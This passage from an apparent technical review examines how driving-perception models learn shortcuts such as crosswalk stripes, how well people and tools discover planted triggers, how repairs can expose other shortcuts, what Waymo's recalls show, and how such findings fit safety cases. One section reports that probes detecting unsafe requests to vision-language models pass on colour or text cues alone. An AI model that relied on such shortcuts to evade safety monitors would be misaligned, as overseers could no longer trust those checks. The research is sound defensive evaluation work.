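The researchers then tried nine methods that generate or assemble images to provoke a given output, so they don't need a picture of the trigger. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Each group saw the images from one method, or from all nine together, and picked each trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%. No single method got people to the right answer more than half the time on average. If some people recognise the trigger and the rest guess, a score of 50% means that only about 43% recognised it:

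(0.50 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.43

People did best with all the methods together, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked for the style triggers.

The style triggers resemble the blur in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues because both affect a large part of the picture and have no outline to highlight. The classifier used by Cardozo and colleagues also did worse with noise than with a square or a stripe when given maps from the harder dataset. Comparable cues in driving would be a film of water on the lens, a camera's colour processing or image compression. They are easy to overlook and can change with a new supplier or a software update.

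These were also multiple-choice questions, so the participants' options included the right answer. An engineer looking for an unknown shortcut has to think of it without such a list, and would presumably do worse.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Many newer experiments still test easier tasks than discovery. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured square in the corner of dog pictures and then added it to pictures of ships. The more dog pictures had the square in training, the more ships the model misclassified. This tests confirmation well, because the researchers knew exactly where to look. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people chose from a list the concepts that a model should not use. They had read an explanation of shortcuts, and for one of the two models the researchers had added possible spurious concepts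 to the list.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy, the clustering method that found the horse tag, under harsher conditions. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images, and a cue matched the class in up to 98% of cases. The rarest combinations of class and cue had eight training images and two validation images. The study used SpRAy to sort the images by cue so that other methods could correct the model, but SpRAy struggled with complex cues and with severe imbalance.

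One of those complex cues was gender, which a model used to recognise blond hair. Gender shows in beards, hairstyles, make-up and the shape of the chin, so the maps did not fall into clean groups, which made it a harder case than the horse tag. "City centre" could be a similar cue for a pedestrian detector, since it combines shopfronts, kerbs, lamp posts and parked bicycles.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, come closest to automatic discovery. They used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce the computations of a network's layers. The learned weights show how strongly one feature influences another. The software flags a feature as spurious if the feature strongly influences a class but is rarely active in pictures of that class. In a model trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

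Nobody has to name a cue before the software runs, but a person still has to interpret the features. Chen and colleagues show results for only two classes, and both shortcuts match earlier findings. They don't report how many shortcuts the software missed or how many false leads it produced.

The rule is also a problem for driving. If nearly every pedestrian in the available images is on a crosswalk, the feature for stripes has a strong influence and is often active when pedestrians are present, so the software would class the stripes as a "causal" concept. Chen and colleagues combined images from three datasets to reduce this risk, but this helps only if some of the datasets show the target without the cue.

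They also compared their method with SAEs on the bird pictures described earlier, in which the background is a known shortcut. The original model recognised 48% of waterbirds on land. After the researchers switched off features associated with the background, this rose to 53% and 56% with two kinds of SAE, and to 71% with the transcoder. These figures measure how well each method can remove a known shortcut. No one has yet measured how often people find unexpected ones with either SAEs or transcoders.

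These newer tests don't overturn the 2022 result, because none of them involved uninformed people searching for an unknown cue. But the 2026 work makes a detection rate worth measuring, because it produces candidate cues without starting from a list of suspected cues.

### When the instrument takes a shortcut

Some interpretability tools are trained on data, so they can learn shortcuts too. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect some property. If it succeeds, researchers may conclude that the model represents that property.

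Zhang, Qiu and colleagues examined this conclusion in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (November 2026). They studied probes that detect unsafe requests to models that process images and text. A question about how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled, so a sound probe should depend on both the picture and the question.

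The researchers measured performance as the chance that an unsafe case gets a higher score than a safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. On three of the five public benchmarks they examined, a classifier that used only simple colour statistics scored between 0.89 and 1.00. On the other two, colour scored only 0.59, but probes that were not given the question still scored 0.88 to 0.90 on new pictures. One of these benchmarks reused many photographs, so splitting it by question put the same photographs in both the training and test data. Looking up the size of the image file was then enough to recover every test label.

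They then paired each photograph with both a harmless and a harmful request, so that the answer could not be predicted from the picture alone. But the wording of the request now gave the answer, and a probe that received a plain grey image instead of the photograph scored 0.96.

The final control used groups of four cases, made by pairing a safe and a hazardous scene each with a request to describe the scene and a request to act. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A probe that uses only the text cannot distinguish the two requests to act, and one that uses only the picture cannot distinguish the two requests about the hazardous scene, so either can rank the unsafe case first in at most half the groups. Probes with access to both the text and the picture ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for one model and 93.0% for the other.

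This shows that the activations contain information about both the scene and the request, but not that the models combine them. When Zhang and colleagues processed the picture and the text separately, a probe given both sets of activations still reached 93.0% and 85.9%. Probes trained on one public benchmark and tested on another scored only 0.48 to 0.67. The study covers two models and eight fixed wordings for the harmless requests, and it did not measure how the models respond.

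Similarly, suppose a developer trains a probe to test whether a driving planner's activations represent "a pedestrian about to cross". In ordinary recordings, people about to cross are mostly at crosswalks, so the probe may detect crosswalks instead. A fair check needs equal numbers of people waiting and people about to cross, both at crosswalks and away from them, so that a probe relying only on crosswalks would do no better than guessing.

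### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of interpretability can reply that the worst results concern heat maps, whereas newer methods look for concepts. The evidence that concept methods do better is mixed. In a 2022 study, TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject a spurious model, although they knew what kind of problem to look for. Dreyer and colleagues found cues in their ox classifier that nobody had named beforehand. But in experiments by Cardozo and colleagues, concept-based explanations usually revealed less about the planted cue than heat maps did. Casper and colleagues also found that images of what activates inner neurons helped people less than images of what activates the output.

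Planted cues may also be poor substitutes for natural ones, though it is unclear whether they are easier or harder to find. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create a very strong link between trigger and output, so real faults may be harder to find. SpRAy's difficulty with complex cues supports this.

Natural shortcuts may also be easier to find because they can appear in more images. Casper and colleagues put each patch in only one of every 3,000 training images, whereas about a fifth of the horse photographs had the source tag. An analyst who looks through pictures of pedestrians will see crosswalk stripes constantly, but may not suspect that they are a shortcut. The test with untagged images in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues is therefore harder than searching for a common natural shortcut. Delzer and Bender used both planted cues and a natural one, the size of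 ovarian follicles, but they were comparing ways to correct models. Nobody in these studies gave the same searchers both kinds of shortcut and compared how many of each they found.

The remaining reply is that software can describe the problem in words, so people don't have to work it out from pictures. People do need help noticing such problems. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) left most kinds of bias out of one of its user studies because people are not very reliable at noticing biases other than social ones, such as gender or age. Most driving shortcuts would not be social, so people would likely overlook them.

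*DEXTER* (2025) generates written reports on a classifier's biases. In its user study, 100 people read reports on models with and without a planted gender bias and rated how well each report showed whether the model was biased. This tests whether a report conveys a bias that readers are asked about, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

*SpurLens* (2025) automates the search for misleading cues in models that process images and text. It compares a model's accuracy on pictures where a cue is strong with its accuracy on pictures where the cue is weak. When the researchers repeated this comparison on just the part of a model that processes images, the results had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with those for the whole model. A shortcut may therefore matter a lot in one component but little in the complete system, or the reverse.

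A misleading description can also do harm. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which drew on 1,150 participants, people tried to predict a classifier's decisions after a short training phase. Those given uninformative explanations did worse than those given none.

### A fair test for driving perception

A test of shortcut discovery for driving would start with a set of detectors, some with planted shortcuts and some without. The organisers should plant the shortcuts by selecting training recordings, for example by keeping only cyclists who ride past a certain type of bollard, because a pasted patch doesn't resemble anything on a real road. Some cues should be objects, some should affect the whole image, and some should work only in combination. The organisers would check that each detector had learned its cue by adding and removing the cue and measuring the effect.

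No complete list of a detector's natural shortcuts exists, but two teams can estimate how many there are by searching the same detector independently and confirming each find with edited images. If the teams find 12 and 10 shortcuts, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is higher if both teams tend to miss the same shortcuts, so they should use different tools.

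The searchers should not know which detectors have planted shortcuts, how many there are or what kind. They should describe each cue they find in their own words rather than choose from a list. Someone who doesn't know which method they used should then apply a rule written beforehand to decide whether each description matches a planted shortcut, such as whether "road markings" counts as a match for "crosswalk stripes".

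The evaluation also has to count false leads. Suppose a tool finds four of five planted shortcuts but produces 100 leads. If it takes two hours to test a lead with edited images, testing the 96 false ones takes 192 hours. The detectors without planted shortcuts show how often searchers report a planted type of cue that the detector doesn't use. Other leads on those detectors still need testing, since they may point to natural shortcuts.

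Every team needs the same limit on working hours and computing time, including time spent on false leads. One team should work without an interpretability tool, using only the images, the detector's errors and the recorded conditions. Casper and colleagues note that studying a model's behaviour directly on existing data may work as well as explaining the model. Only a comparison under equal limits can show whether a tool adds anything. If a tool learns from examples, the organisers should also make sure that no street appears in both its training and test data, because otherwise the tool may just recognise the place.

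The test also needs more than a few planted shortcuts. Even if a team found all 12 in a test, the true detection rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. That figure would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones, so a test using only small objects would not measure the detection rate for water on the lens.

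## When a discovered trigger counts as closed

A triggering condition is closed when there is good evidence that it no longer leads to hazardous behaviour, including in situations not used in the repair. If a developer learns that its pedestrian detector relies on crosswalk stripes, and that the car fails to brake for some people who cross where there are none, that knowledge alone does not make the car safer.

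A developer can add the images from a failed test to the training set until the detector finds that pedestrian, but the trigger may still be open because the detector may have learned only that street. Accepting the risk may be reasonable, but it leaves the trigger open. The moving drink can in the earlier example still makes the car brake. ISO cautions in its 2019 text that a false alarm in a customer's car calls for a new decision about countermeasures, even if the system meets its target for false alarms.

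### The options in the standard

The 2019 text lets a developer improve the system, restrict the function, hand control to the driver or counter misuse.

Developers can improve the system by retraining the detector, moving a sensor or adding a different type of sensor, such as a lidar that makes up for the camera detector's reliance on stripes.

In one of ISO's examples of restriction, lane keeping steers less when the camera cannot see the lane clearly. In another, when low afternoon sun blinds the camera, the function continues with less authority, using radar and other sensors. This works because the car can detect that the sun has blinded its camera. Since it can't detect that it has missed a pedestrian, a restriction for the stripes would have to apply wherever people cross between junctions, which is most of a city.

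Handing control to the driver suits conditions that affect the whole drive, such as a snowstorm that blinds every sensor. ISO also requires the driver to be able to manage the handover itself, which rules out a handover when a pedestrian is 1.5 seconds ahead. Handover is also not an option at Level 4, where there is no driver to take over.

In ISO's example of countering misuse, a lane-keeping system may steer wrongly where lane markings cross before a construction zone. A driver with no hands on the wheel could not correct it in time, so the developer adds a sensor that detects hands-off driving and warns the driver. The camera still misreads the markings, but ISO then treats the risk as acceptable, citing studies in which test drivers kept control.

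Restrictions, handovers and warnings limit the harm a trigger can cause without fixing the underlying weakness. That may be enough for safety, but the trigger becomes dangerous again if a later version lifts the restriction or drivers ignore the warning.

### Repairing a shortcut

The simplest repair is to rebalance the training data. If 5% of the pedestrians are away from crosswalks, giving each of them 19 times the weight gives the two groups equal total weight. This normally requires someone to label the groups first, although *ExMap* (2024) avoids this by using explanation heatmaps. Reweighting also adds no variety, because it reuses the same few pedestrians.

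Another repair is to edit the cue. The developer paints out the stripes under some pedestrians and adds stripes to other images, so that stripes no longer predict a pedestrian. Training can also penalise reliance on the cue directly:

training loss = error on the correct label + μ × difference between the outputs for x and x′

Here x′ is a copy of image x with the cue changed, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. A developer could apply a similar penalty to a concept direction inside the network, such as a concept activation vector for stripes.

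Retraining only the last layer takes less compute than retraining the whole network. It changes how much each learned pattern contributes to the output but not the patterns themselves, so it can work only if the network already represents people well. Alavi (2026) tried this with edited images on two networks in *Peel, Don't Whack*. The first had learned from a large photograph collection before it learned to classify birds, and its accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 66.5% to 95.7%. The second had learned only from pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues, and its worst-group accuracy reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% when the whole network was retrained.

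### When one repair exposes another shortcut

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen a model's reliance on others. In UrbanCars, one of the paper's benchmarks, a model must tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, both the background and an object near the car usually match the type of car. In *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), a model with standard training scored 97.6% on average but 28.4% on the worst combination of car, background and object.

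In Alavi's later runs, a method that gives more weight to examples the model first got wrong removed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds. But the gap for cars with an unusual object beside them widened to 16.4 percentage points.

Alavi explains such results with a simple linear model. Each cue adds evidence when it points the right way and subtracts the same amount when it points the wrong way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clearly visible person contributes 2 units, stripes 1.5 and a traffic light 3, and that the detector reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero.

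| Pedestrian's surroundings | Before repair | Stripes no longer count | Traffic light no longer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and light | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Stripes only | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Light only | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Repairing the stripes makes the detector miss a second group, because the stripes had been making up for the missing traffic light. The detector relies on the light no more than it did before. Repairing the light instead makes the detector work for every group, since the person now outweighs the one remaining shortcut. Alavi proves that in this model, further repairs never reduce performance on the worst group, even when performance on other groups drops.

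Trained networks behaved in broadly the same way. On bird pictures with two cues, a background and a watermark, editing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Editing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. When Alavi planted eight cues in the cat and dog pictures and repaired four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the four unrepaired cues were misleading.

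A developer rarely knows all the cues a model relies on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones, and that the usual tests check only the known ones. *MiMu* (2025), a method for handling multiple shortcuts, is designed to reduce their influence rather than eliminate it, and does not resolve how the shortcuts interact.

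The quality of the edits matters too. Alavi's best results came from exact edits, which are possible when researchers assemble the images from separate layers. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars reached 94.1% with exact edits and 72.0% with edits from an image generator. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. Edits can also do harm by changing the object itself. When 5% of the edited bird pictures showed the wrong bird under the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% in a model repaired only for backgrounds. A driving developer would risk a similar drop if the software that paints out the stripes sometimes paints out the pedestrian too.

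### Correcting errors during the drive

A developer can also leave the detector unchanged and make the car act more cautiously on its output. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this in simulation on a system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. They combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in 45 scenarios, which were all those with fog and rain.

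The researchers then trained a second network on about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states. From the perception models' output, it produces a set of states the car might really be in. The software picks the most dangerous state in the set for the controller to use. If the perception models place the next car 40 metres ahead and the set runs from 25 to 45 metres, the controller uses 25 metres.

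This kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios, and the runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the set did not contain the true state at some point. If the next car is really 20 metres ahead, assuming 25 is not cautious enough. The method's safety proof requires the set to contain the true state every time, but on test data it did so in only 91.2% of cases. Miao and colleagues point out that any method that learns the set from data has this problem. The choice of controller probably matters as well, since nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller and none involved the simplest one.

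The second network learned how perception fails in weather the researchers had chosen. Its training would not lead it to widen the set for a pedestrian without stripes unless the data included such failures, so the method is better suited to containing known triggers than to guarding against unknown ones.

### A test for closure

Before calling a trigger closed, a developer should be able to show that the error no longer occurs on fresh examples, the model no longer relies on the trigger, performance has not worsened on any other group, and the vehicle behaves safely.

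Fresh examples come from streets, days and people not used in the repair. If 300 independent approaches produce no misses, the zero-event bound puts the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

Those approaches could all include a traffic light that makes up for the missing stripes, so the developer also has to test how much the detector relies on the stripes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses pairs of UrbanCars images that differ only in the background, with the car, its pose and the nearby object unchanged. It also changes the background and nearby object together, which is useful when either cue could stand in for the other. The developer would add and remove stripes and measure how much the detector's pedestrian score changes. Checking only whether the pedestrian disappears from the output isn't enough. In Alavi's test with eight cues, such a check found no shortcut in three of five runs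 because the remaining cues outweighed the one that had changed.

Any edit can change the score, so the developer also needs a placebo edit for comparison, such as repainting the road with different asphalt. When Alavi compared against minor changes such as crops and flips, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits. When the comparison used placebos of the same kind as the real edit, the test confirmed none.

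To check the other groups, the developer compares the old and new detectors on every combination of known cues. Eight cues that are each present or absent give 256 combinations, so the developer has to start with the common or especially dangerous ones. For the final check, the developer runs whole approaches, as described earlier. The 2019 text also calls for retesting functions that depend on the changed one, and for documenting complete testing of any release meant for production.

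A restriction or a runtime correction can pass the last check while the model still relies on the same cue. Such a trigger is best recorded as contained, along with the restriction or correction that contains it.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to describe several repairs in public. When it recalls its software, it files a report with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

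NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) concerns an empty Waymo car that hit a wooden utility pole on 21 May 2024 while pulling over slowly in a Phoenix alley. *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* (Hope, 2024) states that the software had "assigned a low damage score" to the pole. This suggests that the car had detected the pole and that the fault lay in how the planning software scored it. WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self driving vehicles for software map updates* (2024) reports that Waymo improved the software's response to poles and added a hard road edge to its map between poles and the driveable area. The map edge helps only where the map is correct, so the car would have to rely on the improved software alone to avoid a newly installed pole.

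NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes Waymo vehicles' collisions with gates and chains to how the system detected the object or how it responded, so the fault could lie in perception or planning. The report counts 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo began releasing the final update on 7 November 2024 and finished on 26 December. The last collision happened on 11 December, and the report doesn't say whether that car already had the update. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, not that it closed the trigger.

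The school-bus recall mainly concerns prediction and planning. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out. The update had made a previously harmless scenario hazardous. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

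On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this as a preliminary finding and mentions another incident two days later. The November fix may have worked as designed, since the car stopped and waited for an answer. But the hazardous behaviour recurred because of the assistant's error, so the repair would fail the last part of the test.

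Two recalls from 2026 are examples of restriction. One followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The car's perception had worked, but its response was wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy of keeping cars away from such roads when flooding is likely. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

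The other recall concerns freeway construction zones and involves both perception and planning. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the cause as failing to recognise the zone, giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

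*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and that the company then stopped freeway trips in all its markets. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. The autumn incidents may have had different causes from those in May, but the June repair had not closed "construction zone on a freeway" as a trigger.

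The reports on gates, school buses, floods and freeways don't mention learned shortcuts, so they provide no evidence about whether a model has stopped relying on a cue.

### How missed triggers come back

Developers use field monitoring to find triggers missed in every earlier stage and repairs that failed. The 2019 text lists field experience, including customer complaints, among the sources for new tests. A failure on the road then goes through the same loop as one found in testing.

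Waymo's monitoring recorded the first school-bus event on 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. The fix began to reach cars 44 days after the first event. By 14 November, Waymo's cars had received 12 citations for the behaviour. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

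A car's own logs may not reveal what its perception missed. If the detector never registers a pedestrian and she gets out of the way, the log records an uneventful drive. Monitoring therefore needs sources that don't depend on the detector, such as another sensor, complaints from the public or, for failures around school buses, the cameras on the bus.

Monitoring can also show whether a repair has worked, but only if the cars still encounter the trigger. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days. To show with 95% confidence that a repair had cut the rate to a tenth of that, Waymo would need about 140 days without an incident at the same level of freeway driving. It would need longer if incidents cluster, as they did when seven cars entered closed lanes on one day. While the cars stay off freeways, days without an incident are not evidence that the repair worked.

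## Whether shortcut discovery can serve as safety evidence

A developer who has searched a detector for shortcuts will want to use that work in the safety case, the structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer might claim that the search found a trigger and the team dealt with it, or that the search no longer finds shortcuts, so few can remain. These claims need very different evidence, though a safety case could easily present both under one heading, such as "interpretability analysis".

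### Openings in the standards

ISO's 2019 text lists fourteen ways to derive tests, and one of them, "Analysis of algorithms and their decision paths", could cover shortcut discovery. An engineer can analyze conventional software this way by reading the program and following its branches. A trained detector has no branch for "pedestrian", so the nearest equivalents are methods such as relevance propagation and sparse autoencoders.

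ISO gives an example of this analysis in the clause on unknown scenarios. A developer testing an image recognition algorithm in simulation analyses the algorithm and its decision paths to identify the real-life triggers it is susceptible to, then puts more emphasis on the scenarios that challenge it most. A developer who discovers that a detector relies on crosswalk stripes, and then simulates more pedestrians away from crosswalks, does much the same.

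However, the same clause lists twelve methods for evaluating residual risk, and analysing decision paths is not one of them. Most of the twelve are tests, on the road or in simulation. Under the 2019 text, developers therefore analyse a model to choose tests, and judge the residual risk mainly from the results.

Annex G of the same text, on training, describes shortcuts without using the word. ISO warns that a system may have learned "coincidental correlations" instead of the essential characteristics of its training data. It suggests testing the system on a second, separately collected and labeled dataset. This works only if the correlation is weaker there.

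The bibliography of the full standard (ISO, 2022) lists three works on interpretability, including the "Clever Hans" paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but these citations do not require developers to do anything. The standard's definitions are more useful to developers because they allow qualitative acceptance criteria and describe validation as based on "examination and tests". A safety argument can therefore include an examination of the model, although ISO's examples of a validation target are test results.

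ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, goes further. Its Annex D treats explainability as a safety-related property of an AI system, according to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026). ISO says in the scope statement that developers can use such properties to construct a safety claim. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the safety measures for training also included sections headed "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". The published version keeps the annex that contained these sections.

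These annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance but set no requirements. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements. The document focuses on helping each project build its own assurance argument. A developer may therefore include a search for shortcuts in that argument, but has to justify what the search proves.

### Whether the evidence has the right form

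Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA examined whether explanation methods produce the type of evidence safety standards call for. They derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a method for building safety cases. One criterion for identifying hazards requires a directed chain of causes from an input condition to hazardous behaviour.

They then judged six types of method by the form of their output. GradCAM heat maps satisfied two criteria, partly satisfied three and failed 14. SHAP, which ranks inputs by their contribution to an output, failed nine. A structural causal model, which uses arrows and equations to calculate what would happen if one variable changed, failed none. They reasoned that a heat map or a ranking, however accurate, has no arrows. A heat map can show that stripes contributed to a detection, but not the remaining steps from a missing crosswalk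 to a car that fails to brake.

The scores depend on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues take "causal" evidence to mean evidence of what happens when someone intervenes, and they acknowledge that other readings would be more neutral between methods. They also note that a causal model with the wrong arrows would get the same score as a correct one.

In their own trial, the researchers altered 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness. The causal model they fitted consistently linked only brightness, darkness and random noise to a change in the planned path. Fog, rain, motion blur and sensor occlusion never entered the model. But when they simply compared the clean clips with the altered ones, they found an effect for all seven changes.

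The highest-scoring method therefore missed four effects that a before-and-after comparison detected. That comparison is also an intervention, like erasing the stripes under a pedestrian. Safety assessors would do better to judge evidence by whether someone changed the suspected cause and measured the result than by the type of diagram it comes in.

### The argument from a find

Suppose an interpretability method suggests that a detector relies on crosswalk stripes. The argument that the developer has found a trigger has three premises:

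1. The detector relies on crosswalk stripes to find pedestrians.
2. Within the operational design domain, some pedestrians cross where there are no visible stripes.
3. When the detector misses one of them for this reason, the car behaves hazardously.

It follows from the premises and ISO's definition that a pedestrian crossing without visible stripes is a triggering condition. Any disagreement will therefore be about the premises.

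An attribution map is weak evidence for the first premise because it can highlight a cue that the model ignores. The developer can test the premise with the same edited images and placebo edits used in the test for closure. If editing the cue barely changes the detector's score, the argument fails.

The second premise is usually the easiest to support, since a few recordings of people crossing between junctions are enough. But the recordings have to show people crossing where the detector's cue is absent. If the detector relies on the dropped kerbs that accompany crosswalks, a pedestrian who crosses at a dropped kerb with worn-away paint is not a counterexample to the detector's rule, and the car may well brake for her.

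The third premise takes the most work to support, because only a test of the whole car, on the road or in simulation, can show whether the car fails to brake.

Moderate doubts about each premise add up to a serious doubt about the conclusion. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the developer is 90% sure of the first premise, 80% sure of the second if the first is true, and 50% sure of the third if both are true. The probability that all three hold is

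0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%

At this stage, the condition belongs in the safety case as a potential trigger.

If the test of the whole car is conclusive, the interpretability method adds little to the proof, but the test team might never have scheduled that test without it. Knowing the cue also helps the developer interpret a failure. If the car misses a pedestrian on one street, the test alone shows only that it failed there. A developer who also knows that the detector depends on stripes can predict which other streets are dangerous and estimate how often cars will encounter them.

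Another objection is that a newly found trigger is evidence against the car, which is true until the developer fixes it. After that, the discovery supports a limited claim about risk. Suppose the car meets such a pedestrian once every 1,000 km and fails to brake for one in 1,000 of them. Fixing the trigger then removes one hazardous event per million kilometres. The risk from other triggers stays the same, and the discovery may even be a reason to suspect that the training data contains more shortcuts of the same type.

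An argument from a discovered shortcut is practical because it doesn't require a good search method. A method that finds only one shortcut in ten can still find a real one. Once edits and vehicle tests have confirmed that trigger, the others the method missed and the false leads it produced don't weaken the argument.

### The argument from an empty search

Now suppose the team repairs everything it has found, searches again and finds nothing. The argument that the detector is probably free of hazardous shortcuts looks like this:

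1. The team searched the detector with a certain method and found no further shortcuts.
2. If a hazardous shortcut remained, the method would probably have found it.

Here the second premise carries nearly all the weight, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a hazardous shortcut remains, and d the probability that the method would find it. If the method gives no false alarms, the probability that a shortcut remains after an empty search is

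p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

In an invented example, 30 of 100 detectors still have a hazardous shortcut, so p = 30%. A method with d = 60% finds the shortcut in 18 of the 30 and misses it in 12. It also finds nothing in the 70 detectors without one, so 12 of the 82 detectors in which it finds nothing, or about 15%, have a shortcut. A method with d = 10% finds only three shortcuts and misses 27, so 27 of the 97 detectors in which it finds nothing, or about 28%, have one.

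| Chance that the method finds a remaining shortcut | Probability before the search | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 97.6% | 30% | 1% |

An empty search with the weakest method adds very little to a safety case. For an empty search to bring the probability of a hazardous shortcut down to 1%, the method would have to find 97.6% of such shortcuts. A team could show this with 95% confidence if the method found all of about 125 planted shortcuts, though the result would apply only to shortcuts like those. No study described earlier measured what share of shortcuts uninformed people find when they search a driving detector.

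Assuming no false alarms is reasonable if the team checks every lead with edited images. The starting probability is harder to defend. The SemanticLens results suggest that some shortcut almost certainly exists, so the 30% has to refer only to shortcuts that are hazardous in this car's operational design domain, and nobody has good data on how common those are. If the starting probability is 90% instead, an empty search by the method with a 60% chance of finding such a shortcut lowers the probability only to 78%.

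After a search finds nothing, a different type of method would be more useful than another run of the same one, because repeated runs may not be independent. Three independent searches, each with a 60% chance of finding a shortcut, would reduce the probability from 30% to about 3% if they all found nothing. But suppose the method finds every shortcut that involves a small object and none that affects the whole image, such as a colour cast from the camera. The first search then finds everything the method can find, and the probability stays at 15% however often the team repeats it.

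Teams are more likely to report that they found and repaired several shortcuts than that they found none. A long list of repairs should sometimes cause concern, even if it looks reassuring, because it can mean that many more shortcuts remain. If a method finds 60% of shortcuts and has found six, the detector probably had about ten, so about four remain. If the method finds only 10%, the detector probably had about 60, so about 54 remain.

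A long test drive without a failure is also an empty search, and ISO accepts it as evidence, but its power follows from its length under the assumptions behind the zero-event bound. The power of a shortcut search has to be measured, because nobody can derive it from the number of heat maps the team looked at.

In 2019, ISO made a related distinction between analysing known triggers and searching for unknown ones. The target for a list of known triggers is to cover the whole list, while the target for a search should include a statistical confidence that triggers pose no unreasonable risk. A shortcut search that finds nothing doesn't provide that confidence if its detection rate is unknown.

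Even a measured detection rate wouldn't give the rate of hazardous behaviour. Suppose a remaining shortcut would cause ten false alarms per million kilometres. A 15% chance that it exists then adds 1.5 per million to the expected rate, which is more than the allowance of one per million in the earlier emergency-braking example. If the shortcut would cause only one false alarm per billion kilometres, the same 15% would hardly matter. To tell these cases apart, the developer would need some estimate of how often an undetected shortcut would cause false alarms.

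### Whether synthetic images test the same thing

Both arguments often depend on edited, generated or simulated images, because real images that differ in only one cue are rare. But a detector might give the right answer on a synthetic street because of some feature of the rendering, and the test would then be weak evidence of how it performs on real streets.

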